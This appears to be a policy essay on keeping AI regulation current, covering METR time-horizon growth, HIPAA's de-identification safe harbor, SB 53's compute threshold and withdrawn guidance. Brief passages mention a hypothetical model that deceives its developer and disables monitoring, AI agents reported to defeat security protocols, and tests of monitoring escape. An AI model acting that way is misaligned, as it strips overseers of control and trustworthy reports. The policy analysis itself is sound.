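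Regulators' speeds vary widely. The Internal Revenue Service explained the property tax deduction about a week after Congress changed it. The European Commission took about three months from opening a consultation to publishing its guidelines on general-purpose models, and experts took about nine months to write the EU's Code of Practice. The International Organization for Standardization says a technical standard usually takes three years. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

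| Document | Time to write | Growth in time horizon meanwhile, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent guidance | 1 week | Under 5% |
| Guidance with a consultation | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| EU code of practice | 9 months | About 6 times |
| Technical standard | 3 years | About 1,000 times |
| US legislative rule | 4 years | About 10,000 times |

The bottom rows are calculations rather than forecasts. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Ten thousand times that is more than a century of full-time work, and METR has no tasks that can measure it.

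The time horizon also leaves out much that regulators want to know. A model that succeeds half the time may be far too unreliable to use. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration occurred mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and labs can easily train models against those checks. Progress in judgment is harder to establish. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" in this area, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

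Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

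The pace itself is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in the doubling time in either direction would still put growth over two years anywhere between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

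Some guidance goes out of date more slowly than AI improves. A five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights would make about as much sense in 2028 as it does now. But suppose a regulator exempts models from extra monitoring until their time horizon is ten times the current record. On METR's trend, a model would pass that threshold in 12 months, well before most agencies could finish a rule to replace the exemption.

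The EU has already had to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards were late. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Without the standards, companies could not get the presumption of conformity and had little other guidance on what the duties required. The duties were due to apply to standalone systems in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them by 16 months for standalone systems and by a year for systems built into products.

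So a late tool can delay the duty it was supposed to explain. That did not happen with the duties for general-purpose models. Their code of practice was also late, by about two months, but the duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, three weeks after the code was published.

### A privacy list from 2000

A safe harbor in American health privacy law is old enough to show how a fixed list ages. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals and insurers may share records freely once the records no longer identify anyone. A rule that the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2000 gives them two ways to meet that standard. One is the safe harbor, which requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, photographs of faces and every date except the year. They may keep the first three digits of a postal code if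 more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. A birth date of March 14, 1958, becomes 1958, and the Chicago postal code 60614 becomes 606.

The list works well against the attack officials mainly had in mind, matching records to public lists such as voter rolls. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin estimated in 2010 that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's people could be uniquely identified under the safe harbor, compared with 10% to 60% for a looser kind of dataset that keeps full dates and towns. Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky tried a real attack in a 2011 study. They checked 15,000 safe-harbor records against commercial marketing data and correctly identified two patients.

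Later researchers used information that the drafters had thought about less. Ji Su Yoo and colleagues (2018) compared newspaper reports of accidents and illnesses with hospital records from Maine and Vermont. Even after cutting the records down to what the safe harbor allows, they could match about 3% of the people in the Maine stories, and 11% of those in the Vermont stories, to a single record. Liangyuan Na and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm that matched about 95% of 4,720 adults to the right record from only basic demographic facts and movement patterns recorded by activity monitors. A real attacker would first need a second dataset with the same people's names and movements.

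These studies measured different things, so their figures do not show a trend. They do suggest that a list can keep working for the data its authors studied but fail for data that hardly existed when they wrote it. An AI safe harbor that lists precautions for chatbots could likewise fail once developers turn their models into agents.

HIPAA has two features that might have kept the list current. The population test for postal codes uses the latest census figures, so it updates automatically. The safe harbor also does not protect a hospital that has "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. But the department said in 2012 that knowing about published re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge. A hospital can therefore read the activity-monitor study and keep releasing such data. The knowledge condition proposed earlier for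 AI safe harbors would need to define knowledge more broadly, or developers could ignore a new attack until somebody used it on their own model.

The other HIPAA route is to hire an expert, who must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasons. An expert can let researchers keep treatment dates, which must be removed under the safe harbor, if other precautions offset the added risk. The expert can also consider data that did not exist in 2000. According to the department's 2012 guidance, some experts certify a dataset only for a limited time because they expect technology and the available information to change.

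This flexible route is more expensive than deleting 18 items because of the expert's fee. Because the rule sets no numerical limit on risk, two experts can also disagree about the same data. Experts don't have to publish their findings, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the route protects patients. An AI regulator that offered a similar alternative should require experts to publish at least the method and the expiry date.

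### The 10^26 threshold

The state AI acts use a fixed compute threshold to decide which models they cover, and it may be going out of date faster than HIPAA's list. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

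SB 53's definition, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, counts the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If Kaplan's figure covered only the original run, many of those models might still exceed 10^26 operations in total. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification on social media that the figure includes the later training. On that basis, most of the 2026 Claude models are probably not frontier models under the act.

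In some cases, whether the act covers a model could depend on the compute used to train its earlier versions. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on an original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Six months later the developer adds 2 × 10^25 more to the same model, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the act covers the new version. If a competitor trains a better model from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations, the act would not cover it.

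Anthropic probably remains covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26, and a reply to the LessWrong post notes that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that the company's largest models used more. The gap concerns individual models, because the act requires transparency and incident reports only for frontier models, according to the National Law Review and Kodama and Chen. If a Claude model below the threshold deceived its developer and disabled its monitoring, SB 53 would not require a report, but Anthropic would have to report the same behaviour in a model above the threshold.

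The law firm Orrick had warned of the opposite problem in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), saying that cheaper computing would push more models over the law's threshold and bring more developers under it. Both effects can happen at once, because cheaper computing lets more companies reach 10^26 while better training methods let the leading companies build more capable models with less computing.

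The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models, but it would also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. For example, if developers needed only a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach a given ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the EU's threshold shortly afterwards.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer competitors. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said this was about a hundredth of the compute that leading models use, but Kaplan puts many of them much closer to the threshold. Sacks may still be right about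 smaller developers, since complying with a safety law costs them a larger share of their revenue.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the threshold by January 1, 2027. It stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan published the new information, but it may still consider that information because it must assess recent evidence.

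### Guidance that disappears

Guidance would be easier to correct than a number in a statute, but for the same reason companies could lose it more easily, as has happened in two other fields.

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice published guidelines on when competitors may work together without breaking antitrust law. The guidelines contained two safe harbors, which the agencies called safety zones. One covered most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent competitors could still do similar work. Suppose six AI labs can study how models deceive their developers. Three of them could work together within the second safety zone, because three independent competitors would remain. If a fourth joined, the group would fall outside the zone but would not necessarily be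 breaking the law.

The old zones would have suited safety research badly, because the public may want every lab to join it. They also didn't protect agreements among competitors to restrict output, and an antitrust enforcer might see a joint pause in development as one. Still, they gave lawyers a definite starting point. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. That December the two agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, saying they were no longer reliable.

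In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that even unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter labs from testing each other's models or sharing news of near misses. Felstead wants the government to restore legal clarity, either through new guidance or through legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Guidance would probably arrive sooner, but new officials could withdraw it, as the last ones withdrew earlier guidance. An existing statute limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss, for joint research ventures that notify the government. Labs could rely on that limit even when the agencies' leadership changes.

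The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went much further in May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice. Some dated from 2011, but one was less than a year old and explained how credit card rules apply to lenders that let shoppers pay in instalments. The bureau said it would keep reviewing the documents and might retain some, but its staff should not enforce or rely on them in the meantime. Lenders that had waited to follow the instalment document saved the money that others had wasted on changing their systems. AI developers who expect similar reversals have good reason to wait too.

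The bureau kept its commentary of worked examples on consumer lending. The commentary went through public notice and comment and appears alongside the regulation, so a new director cannot remove it with a short announcement. The bureau can still amend it and has done so many times. This suggests that an agency can keep examples durable and reasonably current by putting small batches through a public procedure, though lending changes far more slowly than AI.

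### Dates, versions and measures of capability

An expiry date forces a regulator to review a safe harbor. How long each condition should last before review depends on what it requires. If a regulator is willing to let the time horizon quadruple before it reviews a list of tests for dangerous capabilities, the list can last about seven months, the time two doublings take. A requirement that two employees approve every copy of the model weights could run for years. The invented safe harbor for model weights gave all its conditions the same two years, which is simple to administer but probably too long for the data cap, because later models may be much smaller or much better at getting around it.

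The regulator must also decide what happens if it misses its own deadline, as the EU's standards bodies did twice. The expiry date would have little effect if the protection continued anyway, but ending the protection at once would deprive careful developers of certainty because an official was late. One compromise would be to turn an expired safe harbor into a rebuttable presumption for six months. Developers would keep most of the benefit, and an injured person could still prove that the old precautions no longer made sense.

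Dated versions also help establish what a developer had to do on a particular day. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defense in data breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards agency. When the publisher revises the framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. A year is generous but workable for passwords and firewalls. On METR's trend, however, the time horizon would grow tenfold in that year, so a similar law for AI might allow 90 days for most changes and less for urgent ones.

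A law that refers to the newest version of a framework, as the Texas AI act does, stays current without new legislation. But it also lets whoever controls the framework change the law's effect. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework. A state can keep such changes out of its law by naming a specific edition, though that edition may become outdated. It could also accept later editions only after a state official confirms that they protect people at least as well.

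Scheduled reviews work less well if they cover the wrong subjects. SB 53's yearly review covers three definitions, but events have pushed California to reconsider much more. In September 2026, nine months after the act took effect, Governor Newsom issued an order that cited AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). By November 18 the state had published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards, independent testing and an emergency power to shut down models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to enact them, which could easily take another year. A regulator could provide for unscheduled reviews in its guidance, for example by promising one within 30 days of any serious incident that an existing safe harbor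 failed to prevent.

Withdrawing guidance or a safe harbor needs its own rules, because reliance defenses protect what a company did before the change, but a released model keeps operating afterwards. Suppose a developer releases a model in May under a safe harbor, the regulator withdraws the safe harbor in July, and someone misuses the model in December. The developer should stay protected for its decision to release the model, but not indefinitely for leaving it online with old safeguards. A fixed period, perhaps 90 days, would give it time to adopt the new precautions before it lost protection for keeping the model online. Except in emergencies, the regulator should also have to explain why it is withdrawing guidance and say what it now thinks the law requires. Neither the antitrust agencies nor the consumer bureau replaced the guidance they withdrew with anything comparable.

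Regulators can make a document go out of date more slowly by choosing what it measures. In the third invented example of a "substantially modified" model, developer D let its model work unsupervised for two days instead of one hour. The model counted as substantially modified because D's published report no longer described its risks accurately. That reason would still apply in 2028, even if two days seems ordinary by then.

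Thresholds need a measurable quantity, and it is hard to find a better one than computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the data but points out that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. For example, in Anthropic's own figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Limits on loss alone would also encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create safety problems of its own.

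Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model's capabilities and of its ability to escape monitoring. These are closer to what the law is meant to address, but tests become too easy as models improve, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. A developer also learns the results only after training, whereas SB 53 calls for definitions that companies can apply before they begin. Examples and guidance also cannot make a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations a frontier model under the act, because the legislature wrote that threshold into the statute.

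A legislature could use both kinds of measure in sequence. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, which it can calculate beforehand, would have to run a set of tests chosen by the regulator. The full duties would apply only if the model reached a specified score. A small company with a harmless model would then pay only for the tests, which answers part of Sacks's objection. A company could no longer keep a dangerous model outside the law by training it efficiently, unless it used fewer than 10^25 operations. The regulator could update the tests every few months through guidance, while the duty to run them would stay in the statute. A new administration that withdrew the tests would therefore have to replace them or explain to a court why a duty that Congress or a state had enacted no longer had any content.
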